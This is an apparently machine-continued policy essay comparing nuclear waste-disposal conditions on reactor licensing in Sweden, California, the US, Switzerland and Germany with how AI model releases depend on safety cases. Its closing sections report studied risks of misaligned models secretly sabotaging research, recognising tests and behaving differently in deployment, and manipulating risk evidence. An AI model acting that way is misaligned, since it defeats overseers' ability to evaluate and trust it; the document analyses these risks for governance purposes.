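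Ringhals 3 entered operation in 1981, and SKB assumes in its plans that the reactor will run for 60 years. It will therefore be close to shutting down when the first canister goes underground. Meanwhile, its spent fuel has to stay in water pools. In August 2021 the Government raised the limit on fuel held at the central store from 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes.

The delay has had some benefits. The fuel has cooled, and SKB has had time to change the waste form, the canister and the site before burying anything. The delay also exposed the main weakness in the early timetables, which allowed decades for cooling the waste but too little time to find a municipality that would accept a repository and to get the project through two reviews.

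### What Sweden now requires of new reactors

Sweden wants to build reactors again, and since 17 June 2026 developers have been able to ask the Government for an early decision. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026) requires the application to describe how the developer intends to take care of the waste. The Government may approve the reactor only if the conditions exist (*det finns förutsättningar*) for taking care of it.

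This is a much weaker test than the one in the Stipulation Act, because the developer need not show a finished method or a place for the waste. The Government says in its bill, *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), that the demands cannot be too far-reaching because the decision comes so early. It declined to define the necessary conditions more closely and left them to be judged case by case.

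There is a good argument for a light test at this stage, because the developer has not built anything and may not have chosen a reactor model. According to the bill, a detailed review of the waste plans will follow at the licensing stage. But *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (1984:14) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires only a general description in the licence application of how the owner will handle, store and finally dispose of the waste. The Government also gave itself no power to attach conditions to its early approval or to withdraw it.

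Developers can still choose the older procedure, in which the Government considers the waste under both the Environmental Code and the Nuclear Activities Act. Under either procedure, the reactor must now go through a form of the stepwise control that SSM applies at Forsmark. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026) requires owners to wait for the regulator's decision before construction, trial operation and routine operation. These checks concern the reactor's own safety, so they do not replace a requirement to have a repository ready.

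The lack of a repository is a practical problem for new reactors. The 2024 permit covers only waste from the 12 reactors in the existing programme, and the court expressly excluded future reactors, according to AFP's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site* (2024). Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, an official inquiry into reactor licensing, concluded in 2025 that waste from new reactors would not fit in any existing or planned Swedish repository.

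Someone will therefore have to pay for another repository. In *Delredovisning 2 av uppdrag att utreda finansiering av kärnavfall från nya reaktorer*, the National Debt Office (Riksgälden) concludes that the main financial risk for an individual owner is that too few companies will build reactors to make a shared repository affordable. It proposes that the state take on part of this risk. Sweden could thus approve new reactors with a well-studied disposal method but no place for their waste, which the word "where" in the 1977 Act was meant to prevent.

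### Was the method feasible, and had anyone shown it in 1979?

The case that KBS-3 is feasible is now strong. Finland uses the same method, and in August 2026 its regulator found that the country's repository met the safety requirements for an operating licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The Finnish government granted the licence on 22 October. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) reports that the operator expects to start burying fuel in the first half of 2027. That would be almost 48 years after Sweden's first fuelling permits.

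The Finnish repository will soon show whether an operator can seal canisters, surround them with clay and fill the tunnels on an industrial scale. No one can observe whether copper lasts 100,000 years, so regulators still have to rely on experiments, natural evidence and calculations, as the reviewers of the KBS reports did. Regulators now have much more of all three, and it is reasonable to expect that a carefully built KBS-3 repository will be safe.

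This success does much less to justify the permits of June 1979, because SKB has since replaced the waste form, canister and site that those permits relied on. Later evidence about copper could not have informed a decision about titanium canisters, and the investigation of the Sternö site was unfinished at the time.

The evidence in 1979 supported a more modest claim, that Swedish engineers would probably find a safe method and a suitable site if they kept looking. That forecast turned out to be good, and the opponents who thought safe disposal impossible have less support now than they had then. But the Act required owners to show how and where the waste could be safely disposed of, and in 1979 they had not yet done so.

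The gap has not caused harm through a failed repository, because none of the fuel has been buried. Storing it in pools gave SKB time to correct its plans, and the waste fund and research duty that Parliament introduced in the 1980s helped pay for and organise the work. But the permits had a lasting effect, because the six reactors that had to pass the full test are the only ones Sweden still operates, and they continue to add to the waste that the Forsmark repository must hold.

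## Similar rules in California, US federal licensing, Switzerland and Germany

Sweden licensed its first two reactors under the Stipulation Act before anyone had settled whether the rock at Sternö was good enough. Sweden's coalition politics may have caused this, or it may be what usually happens when a government makes reactor approval depend on proof of safe waste disposal. California, the US federal regulator, Switzerland and West Germany all linked reactors to waste disposal in the late 1970s, with different results.

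### California's ban on new reactors

In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have barred new reactors until the state had judged a permanent waste disposal method to be safe. The state legislature had prepared milder laws, to take effect only if the proposition failed. These laws amended the Warren-Alquist Act of 1974, under which the California Energy Commission certifies new power plants.

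California's main provision, *Section 25524.2* of the Public Resources Code (2019), forbids the Commission to certify a new nuclear plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste exists and has federal approval. The disposal method must be permanent, but no repository has to be built first.

After making the finding, the Commission must report it to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject it. If the Commission then re-examines the matter and repeats the finding, only a statute passed by both houses can overturn the finding. Meanwhile, the Commission can process applications, but nobody may start installing permanent equipment.

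The section exempts four reactors that the utilities had already begun, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. The Diablo Canyon reactors entered commercial operation in 1985 and 1986, about ten years after the ban.

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. A district court agreed with them, but an appeals court did not. In April 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*.

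The Court agreed with the utilities that a state ban based on safety would be invalid, because federal law covers the whole field of nuclear safety. But states still decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense, and California described its purpose as economic. Without a disposal method, spent fuel would fill the storage pools, and the owners might face unpredictable costs or have to shut down their reactors. A state legislative committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

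Critics of the ban doubted this explanation because the ban had grown out of a safety campaign. The Court declined to look for the legislators' real motives, partly because California could have refused new plants one by one on economic grounds anyway. The appeals court had pointed out that the state was concerned with whether a disposal method existed and left its adequacy to the federal government. California's rule therefore never required the state to review a safety case like KBS-1.

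The ban is still in force. The Energy Commission has never made the required finding, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis of a nuclear power bill by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. Diablo Canyon is the state's only operating nuclear plant, and its two reactors are due to close in 2029 and 2030.

The bill, AB 2647, began as an attempt to end the ban, but legislators had reduced it to a study by May 2026 (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). The governor announced on 30 September that he had signed it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026). The final text gives the Energy Commission until January 2028 to assess what new reactors could contribute, according to CalMatters' summary (*AB 2647*, 2026). Lisa Calderon, who wrote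 the bill, complained that state agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 energy scenarios because of the ban.

It is hard to say how many reactors the ban prevented. The district court found that the ban made further investment "an unreasonable risk" and that the utilities would revive their plans if the courts struck down this and other provisions. But the utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not build until most of California's certification system was gone.

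Cost has been another obstacle. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, a long-time energy specialist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, says that no Californian power company has had "the slightest interest" in building more reactors at such a price. Cavanagh is not neutral, since he worked on the brief that defended the ban in 1983. Still, the ban probably mattered most around 1980, when the utilities had plans they could have revived, and less once they had lost interest.

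### The federal "waste confidence" finding

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. Federal law does not require an applicant to explain how the waste will be permanently disposed of. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until the agency had definitively found that safe disposal was possible.

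The NRC refused, but it added that it would not continue to license reactors without "reasonable confidence" that safe disposal would come in due course, as an appeals court noted in a 1978 ruling reproduced by Justia. The NRC had in effect made further licensing depend on its confidence in a repository that another part of the federal government would build, and it would judge for itself whether it had that confidence.

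The courts considered this confidence after two power stations began running out of storage space. Vermont Yankee wanted to raise the capacity of its pool from 600 to 2,000 fuel assemblies, and Prairie Island in Minnesota from 198 to 687. Opponents feared that the sites would become permanent waste stores. In response, the NRC relied on its 1977 statement, although it had never held a hearing to test the evidence for that statement.

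The case reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which told the NRC in *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979) to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that somewhere else would be available for the fuel by 2007–09, when the plants' licences expired, and, if not, whether there was reasonable assurance that the fuel could safely stay where it was. The judges left the permits for the larger pools in force because suspending them "would effectively shut down the plants". The Natural Resources Defense Council then asked for a halt to further licensing, and the NRC's chairman refused in a letter that November (NRC (1979)).

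The NRC took five years to answer the court. Its *Rulemaking on the Storage and Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1984) found reasonable assurance that safe storage and disposal were possible. The NRC later revised its forecasts as follows.

| Decision | When the NRC expected a repository | How long fuel could safely stay at a plant after its licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
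| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

Between 1984 and 1990, the expected date for a repository was pushed back by at least 16 years. By 2010, after 20 years of work, the Department of Energy had decided to withdraw its application for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and it had no other candidate site. A forecast of "when necessary" set no date by which it could be proved wrong.

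Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision. They won in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The court reasoned that every later reactor licence would rely on the waste confidence decision, so the NRC had to examine its environmental consequences properly. That meant looking at both the chance of an event and the harm it would cause:

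*overall risk = probability of the event × harm if it happens*

The NRC had considered only how likely a repository was, not what would happen without one. It could have ignored that possibility if the chance was "remote and speculative", but "reasonable assurance" of success did not mean that failure was that unlikely. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a repository, for example, still has to plan for a one-in-ten chance that the fuel will stay at the power stations indefinitely. The judges wrote that the NRC seemed to have no long-term plan "other than hoping for a geologic repository". They also found its study of leaks and fires in the storage pools inadequate.

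In response, the NRC stopped all licensing activities that relied on the decision, according to its *Waste Confidence* page. The pause lasted about two years and did not affect reactors with valid licences, which went on producing waste.

The NRC replaced the waste confidence decision with a new rule in 2014. The rule rests on a general study of the environmental effects of storing spent fuel after a reactor closes, including the possibility that nobody ever builds a repository. Midpage's *New York v. U.S*, a summary of the later court case, lists some of the study's assumptions: owners will empty their pools within 60 years and replace the dry storage casks every 100 years, and institutions will always exist to look after them. Opponents called these assumptions speculative, but the D.C. Circuit (2016) rejected their challenge and found that the NRC had not acted arbitrarily.

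The NRC was more candid in the 2014 rule than in the forecasts it replaced, because the rule allows for the possibility that no repository is built. But the rule also removed most of what was left of the original condition. The NRC can now license a reactor without expecting a repository by any date, as long as it has studied the effects of not having one. The assumption of permanent supervision is the hardest to defend, and the Stipulation Act was meant to make such supervision unnecessary.

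### Switzerland's split verdict

The Swiss Parliament adopted its rule on 6 October 1978, the day after the Swedish Government formally refused its first two permits. The safety regulator, HSK, set out the requirements in *Gutachten zum Projekt Gewähr 1985* (2012), its review of the evidence that the operators later submitted. A new reactor could get a general licence only if the permanent, safe disposal of its waste was guaranteed. Owners of plants that were already further along needed a project that offered assurance (*Gewähr*) of such disposal.

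The Swiss authorities extended the condition to existing power stations. Orders in 1978 and 1979 allowed Beznau, Mühleberg, Gösgen and Leibstadt to operate on condition that a satisfactory project existed by 31 December 1985. Sweden had left its running reactors out of the Stipulation Act, so the Swiss rule was much tougher on paper. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, had said when it presented the draft that it would decide on general licences itself, after hearing the cantons and obtaining expert opinions.

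The plant owners gave the work to Nagra, the national cooperative for radioactive waste. It finished Project Gewähr in January 1985, with one model repository in marl for low- and intermediate-level waste and another in the crystalline bedrock of northern Switzerland for high-level waste. According to *Swiss federal authorities*, an account by HSK's successor ENSI, Nagra had to show from borehole data that a safe repository was possible in Switzerland, but did not have to propose building one at a particular place. KBS had read the Swedish Act in the same way.

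The Government announced that it would give its verdict in 1987, then postponed it. That December, a member of Parliament complained in Swiss Parliament's *Interpellation Weder-Basel* (1988) that the project's status was still unclear two years after the deadline. The Government had told Parliament that it would rule on the evidence and the existing plants' operating licences together (Swiss Parliament (1988)).

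On 3 June 1988, the Swiss Government accepted the project for low- and intermediate-level waste. For high-level waste, the Swiss Federal Office of Energy reports that the Government considered the repository's safety proven but did not accept the proof of a site, because Nagra had not shown that there were large enough bodies of rock with the necessary properties.

Swedish ministers had found almost the same gap in KBS-1 in 1978, but they asked only for a few more boreholes. The Swiss Government told the operators to continue their research and extend it to sedimentary rock, which was a much larger task. Meanwhile the reactors kept running, including Leibstadt, which had started in 1984, before Nagra finished Project Gewähr.

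The new research led Nagra to turn from the crystalline rock to Opalinus Clay, a dense sedimentary rock. HSK's history of the Swiss programme, *Historischer Abriss der bisherigen Entscheidungen und Tätigkeiten*, says the crystalline rock was shelved in the second half of the 1990s. In 2002 Nagra published results from the Zürcher Weinland, north of Zurich. It concluded that the clay there was suitable and that a repository would meet the official safety criteria, according to its *Feasibility of safe deep disposal of high-level waste in Switzerland confirmed*. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy records that the Government accepted this proof on 28 June 2006, more than 20 years after the original deadline. In 2022 Nagra chose a different area with the same clay, Nördlich Lägern, for the actual repository.

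The deadline did not stop any reactor, but the Government's verdict improved the research. If it had accepted the crystalline rock in 1988, the operators would have had less reason to look for a better one.

### Provision for disposal in West Germany

German law makes the federal government responsible for building repositories, as the government confirmed in a 2015 report to Parliament (Deutscher Bundestag). A reactor owner could hardly prove that a repository would be safe when the state was going to design and build it. The owner had to meet a more limited requirement, *Entsorgungsvorsorge*, or provision for disposal.

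The German federal government attached its principles for reactor owners' provision for waste disposal to its *Bericht der Bundesregierung zur Situation der Entsorgung der Kernkraftwerke* (1977). The report also contained an assessment by two expert commissions of whether a planned national disposal centre was feasible. The centre would reprocess spent fuel and bury the waste at one site, Gorleben in Lower Saxony. State governments issued reactor licences under federal supervision, so they had to decide whether an owner's provision was good enough.

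The courts at first took the requirement seriously. In 1977 administrative courts in northern Germany kept construction of the Brokdorf reactor halted, partly because there was no assured way to deal with its waste. In 1979 the government of Lower Saxony declared that the reprocessing plant at Gorleben was not politically feasible, which removed the central part of the federal plan.

The federal and state governments responded by changing what counted as provision. Under revised principles of 1980, an owner had to show where the spent fuel would go for the next six years, and could rely on temporary stores and foreign reprocessing contracts. Exploration of the salt at Gorleben continued separately. Work at Brokdorf resumed in 1981, and the reactor started in 1986.

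The new test depended on things an owner could realistically control, and a reviewer could check a contract or a storage building much more easily than a claim about the distant future. But it only tested whether there was somewhere to put the fuel for now. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 because Parliament had decided to end nuclear power, and the country still had no repository for their high-level waste.

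### The four rules compared

| Rule | Who had to show what | Who judged | What happened when proof fell short | Did reactors run meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | The federal government had to approve a demonstrated disposal method | The Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | The ban on new plants continued | The exempted reactors did; nobody built new ones |
| US federal licensing, from 1977 | The NRC had to have reasonable confidence in future disposal | The NRC, subject to the courts | In 1979 the court asked for better reasons; in 2012 it struck down the finding | Yes, though the NRC paused licensing after the 2012 ruling |
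| Switzerland, 1978 | Operators had to present a project assuring safe disposal | The Federal Council, advised by HSK | The Government ordered more research | Yes |
| West Germany, 1977 | Owners had to show provision for their spent fuel | State authorities and the courts | Courts stopped work at Brokdorf; governments later eased the test | Yes; Brokdorf started after a delay |

### Why only California's rule kept reactors out

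California's condition required the federal government to approve a disposal method, which it had no reason to do. Neither the Energy Commission nor a utility could give that approval, however much they wanted a reactor. In 1984 the NRC found that disposal in a mined repository was technically feasible, which was enough for its own licences. But it has never found that anyone has demonstrated such a technology, which is what California requires.

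In 1982 the US Senate tried to remove the obstacle by voting for an amendment declaring that a new federal waste law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The Supreme Court concluded that Congress had ultimately left the states to decide whether the law met their requirements.

But outside approval cannot be the whole explanation. German reactor owners also depended on a repository they did not control, and when the plan for it collapsed, the authorities accepted temporary storage instead. California's legislature could have relaxed its rule similarly at any time in the past 50 years, but it has been under less pressure because no company there has a finished reactor waiting for permission.

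An explanation based on the cost of refusing permission fits the evidence from all the countries better. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least 10 million dollars on a proposed plant before it filed its first formal notice. Rydberg estimated that the owners of Sweden's two finished reactors lost that much in five to ten weeks of delay. California avoided losses on that scale by exempting reactors already under way. A later proposed ballot initiative would have applied the same waste test to Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, but the exemption is still in the law.

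Elsewhere, the authorities repeatedly avoided closing plants or leaving them idle for long. The American judges said in 1979 that they did not want to shut down two power stations. Switzerland let its reactors run for two decades past the deadline. A large investment does not guarantee a permit, since a German court stopped work on the partly built Brokdorf reactor for several years, and Sweden refused fuel to two nearly finished reactors in 1978. But in both countries the owners were eventually allowed to run their reactors. Five cases are too few to separate this reluctance from the effects of reactor prices and public support for reactors.

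Extendable deadlines made it easier to let reactors run, but they were probably more a symptom than a cause. A long delay favours whichever side benefits from the existing situation. When the Swiss deadline passed, the Government would have had to close working power stations to enforce it, whereas in California new reactors are kept out if nobody acts.

Vague wording does not explain the difference either. California's law does not define "demonstrated", and the Supreme Court said in 1983 that it would have been useful to know how the state interpreted the word, but this uncertainty did not help the utilities. Swedish ministers found a way to grant the permits even though their law's phrase, "absolutely safe", sounds much stricter.

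The Swiss Government made its standard more precise by judging safety and site separately, which made clear what was missing. It could be this clear because it let the reactors run anyway. In Sweden in 1979, ministers could not have admitted that the proof of suitable rock was incomplete and still allowed the reactors to be fuelled, because the Act made fuelling conditional on that proof.

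## How AI releases are tied to safety cases today

A developer can release a new AI model in California, New York or the European Union without a regulator's permission, whereas the Stipulation Act made it a crime to fuel a reactor before the Government had agreed. Current AI laws in these places require the largest developers to publish or file documents about risk. They can then release the model, though EU officials can intervene afterwards.

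Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have internal rules that come closer to a permit. Under these rules, some decisions depend on an argument that the model is safe enough, but each company judges its own argument.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the protective measures each one required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the measures in place before reaching the next level. The 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

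Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, explains why. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

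Anthropic's main document is now a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains whether Anthropic believes their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it does not publish a Risk Report with every release.

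The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if the case depends heavily on the argument that the model's marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already create.

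Anthropic must get an outside review of any report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. But they cannot block a release, and under the normal timetable they receive the report after the executives have approved it.

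Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and its own protections are worse. Neither situation is likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing voluntarily in other cases.

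A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, so that one year produces as much progress as two years did before. For example, if researchers normally achieve a ninefold effective increase in scale each year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in a year.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, but it is unclear whether the stricter review rule now applies, because the rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold, while the statement to investors was about the company's overall progress.

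### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

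OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that means in practice. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure the company must be, so the framework commits it to little. This criticism is fair, because a safeguard that blocks most attacks may or may not be sufficient, and OpenAI itself decides whether it is.

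On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, would reach the framework's Critical level of hacking ability. Within two weeks, the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and still referred to the 2025 framework. Under certain conditions, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

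The rating led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards, so the framework had some effect. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough to release the model. It was also revising the rules while preparing the model for release.

Google uses the term "safety case" most directly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, developers must write a safety case arguing that they have reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body then reviews the safety case, and general release follows only if the body approves (Google DeepMind, 2025). In a later announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

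Google's rule is the closest of the three to the Stipulation Act, but the applicant and the judge both work for Google. The company also acknowledges that some of its monitoring tools are unfinished, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 update added earlier warning levels and stricter security against theft by insiders and well-funded groups.

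### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They send the state's emergency services office separate summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

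SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, and no official approves the report. Its strongest provision requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break state law.

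New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that replaced the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, contained a similar ban, but California's governor vetoed it.

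The EU's rules are stricter. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and one way to meet them is to follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. A developer that signs the code must set criteria for acceptable risk and release a model only after deciding that it meets them. The developer must also normally give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on the model by release.

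The AI Office does not have to approve the report. However, since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. By the time officials use these powers, people may already depend on the model. Withdrawal also works poorly for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can keep a copy.

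Developers still write much of the standard that regulators hold them to, because company frameworks and these laws depend on each other. GovAI writes that the frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate governance framework that explains how its existing practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

The US federal government relies mainly on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's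 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

| Rule | What the developer must show, and to whom | Standard | When | Who can refuse | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report, to its executives and then the public | Benefits justify the risks | Every 3–6 months, plus an analysis when it releases a much more capable model | The executives, and sometimes the board and Trust | Internal investigation; delay in limited cases |
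| OpenAI's framework | Evidence on capabilities and safeguards, to an internal group | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Before release; during development for Critical models | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by the board | More safeguards before release |
| Google's framework | A safety case, to an internal body | Severe risks at an acceptable level | Before general release, once a model reaches a critical level | The internal body | No general release |
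| EU code of practice | A model report, to the AI Office | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Normally by release | The developer; the Commission can act afterwards | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | A framework and a model report, to the public | Compliance with the developer's own framework | By release | No official | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
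| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | By release | No official | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### How a safety case for a model is built

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new chatbot will not help an ordinary science graduate make a biological weapon. It could build the case in four steps:

1. **The claim.** Releasing the model will not significantly increase the chance that such a person causes a catastrophe.
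2. **The conditions of use.** The public can reach the model only through the developer's servers, with filters running on every conversation, and the weights stay secret.
3. **The argument.** Either the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or the filters reliably stop people from getting it.
4. **The evidence.** Specialists test what the model knows, and hired attackers try to get past the filters.

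A safety case depends on the conditions of release as much as on the tests. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the filters, so the half of the argument that relies on the filters no longer holds. A new version of the model, a longer list of trusted users or a newly discovered way around the filters can also make the safety case out of date.

It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because it may fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or prompting it to reason step by step. By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling increasingly to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for AI research ability, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted.

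Evidence about safeguards has a different limit. If attackers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit for the success rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

*highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Even if 3,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a million similar attempts on the public service might produce about 1,000 successes. The rate may be higher still, because real attackers learn from their failures and share what works.

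A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by setting requirements for specific safeguards. Anthropic tried this in its earlier policies but now considers them too rigid because models and protective methods change quickly. It prefers to require a strong argument and let developers choose the evidence. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

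### A worked example from August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed public safety cases. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses its models for much of its own work, so a misaligned model might secretly sabotage research or influence the training of later models.

Anthropic divides the argument into eight main claims. Some concern monitoring and other ways to limit the damage. The rest cover what the models can do, how they are likely to behave and whether Anthropic has considered the right dangers. An important one is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

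- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The specific training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment, in which researchers examine a model's behaviour, makes it unlikely.

The argument can be valid even though each of its four claims is weaker than its conclusion, because several independent pieces of moderate evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10 per cent and that each piece of evidence divides the odds by three. If the four pieces are independent, the odds fall 81-fold and the chance drops to about 0.14 per cent. But if all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may count as only one piece,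 which leaves the chance at about 3.6 per cent.

The report lists four limitations, and each weakens a particular part of the argument.

| Limitation that Anthropic acknowledges | Claim it weakens most |
|---|---|
| Models may be better at acting secretly than Anthropic believes | Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities |
| Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow | Experience with earlier models is a good guide |
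| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | The alignment assessment would reveal misalignment |
| Misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | Expected harm from such misalignment is low |

The third limitation is probably the most serious. A model that recognises that it is being tested could behave well in the test and differently in real use. That would undermine the current assessment and might also undermine what Anthropic learned from testing earlier models, so two of the four supporting claims could fail together.

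Outside critics of this type of report have mostly disputed the reasoning, not the conclusion. In 2025, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage and agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument and the use of evidence. Anthropic did not have to commission an outside review of the August report, because it had not yet concluded that its threshold for automated research had been met.

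The August report includes a review by Claude. This may help catch gaps and errors, but it cannot be independent evidence that Claude models are trustworthy. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and says reviewers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

### Proposals for stricter rules

Some AI companies now want more than disclosure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. This would move the check to well before release, which makes sense if a model can cause harm during training or internal use. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration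 and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development generally. He wants states to be able to adopt stricter rules in most areas.

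Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps toward making AI releases conditional on safety. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models while its protections catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve later ones.

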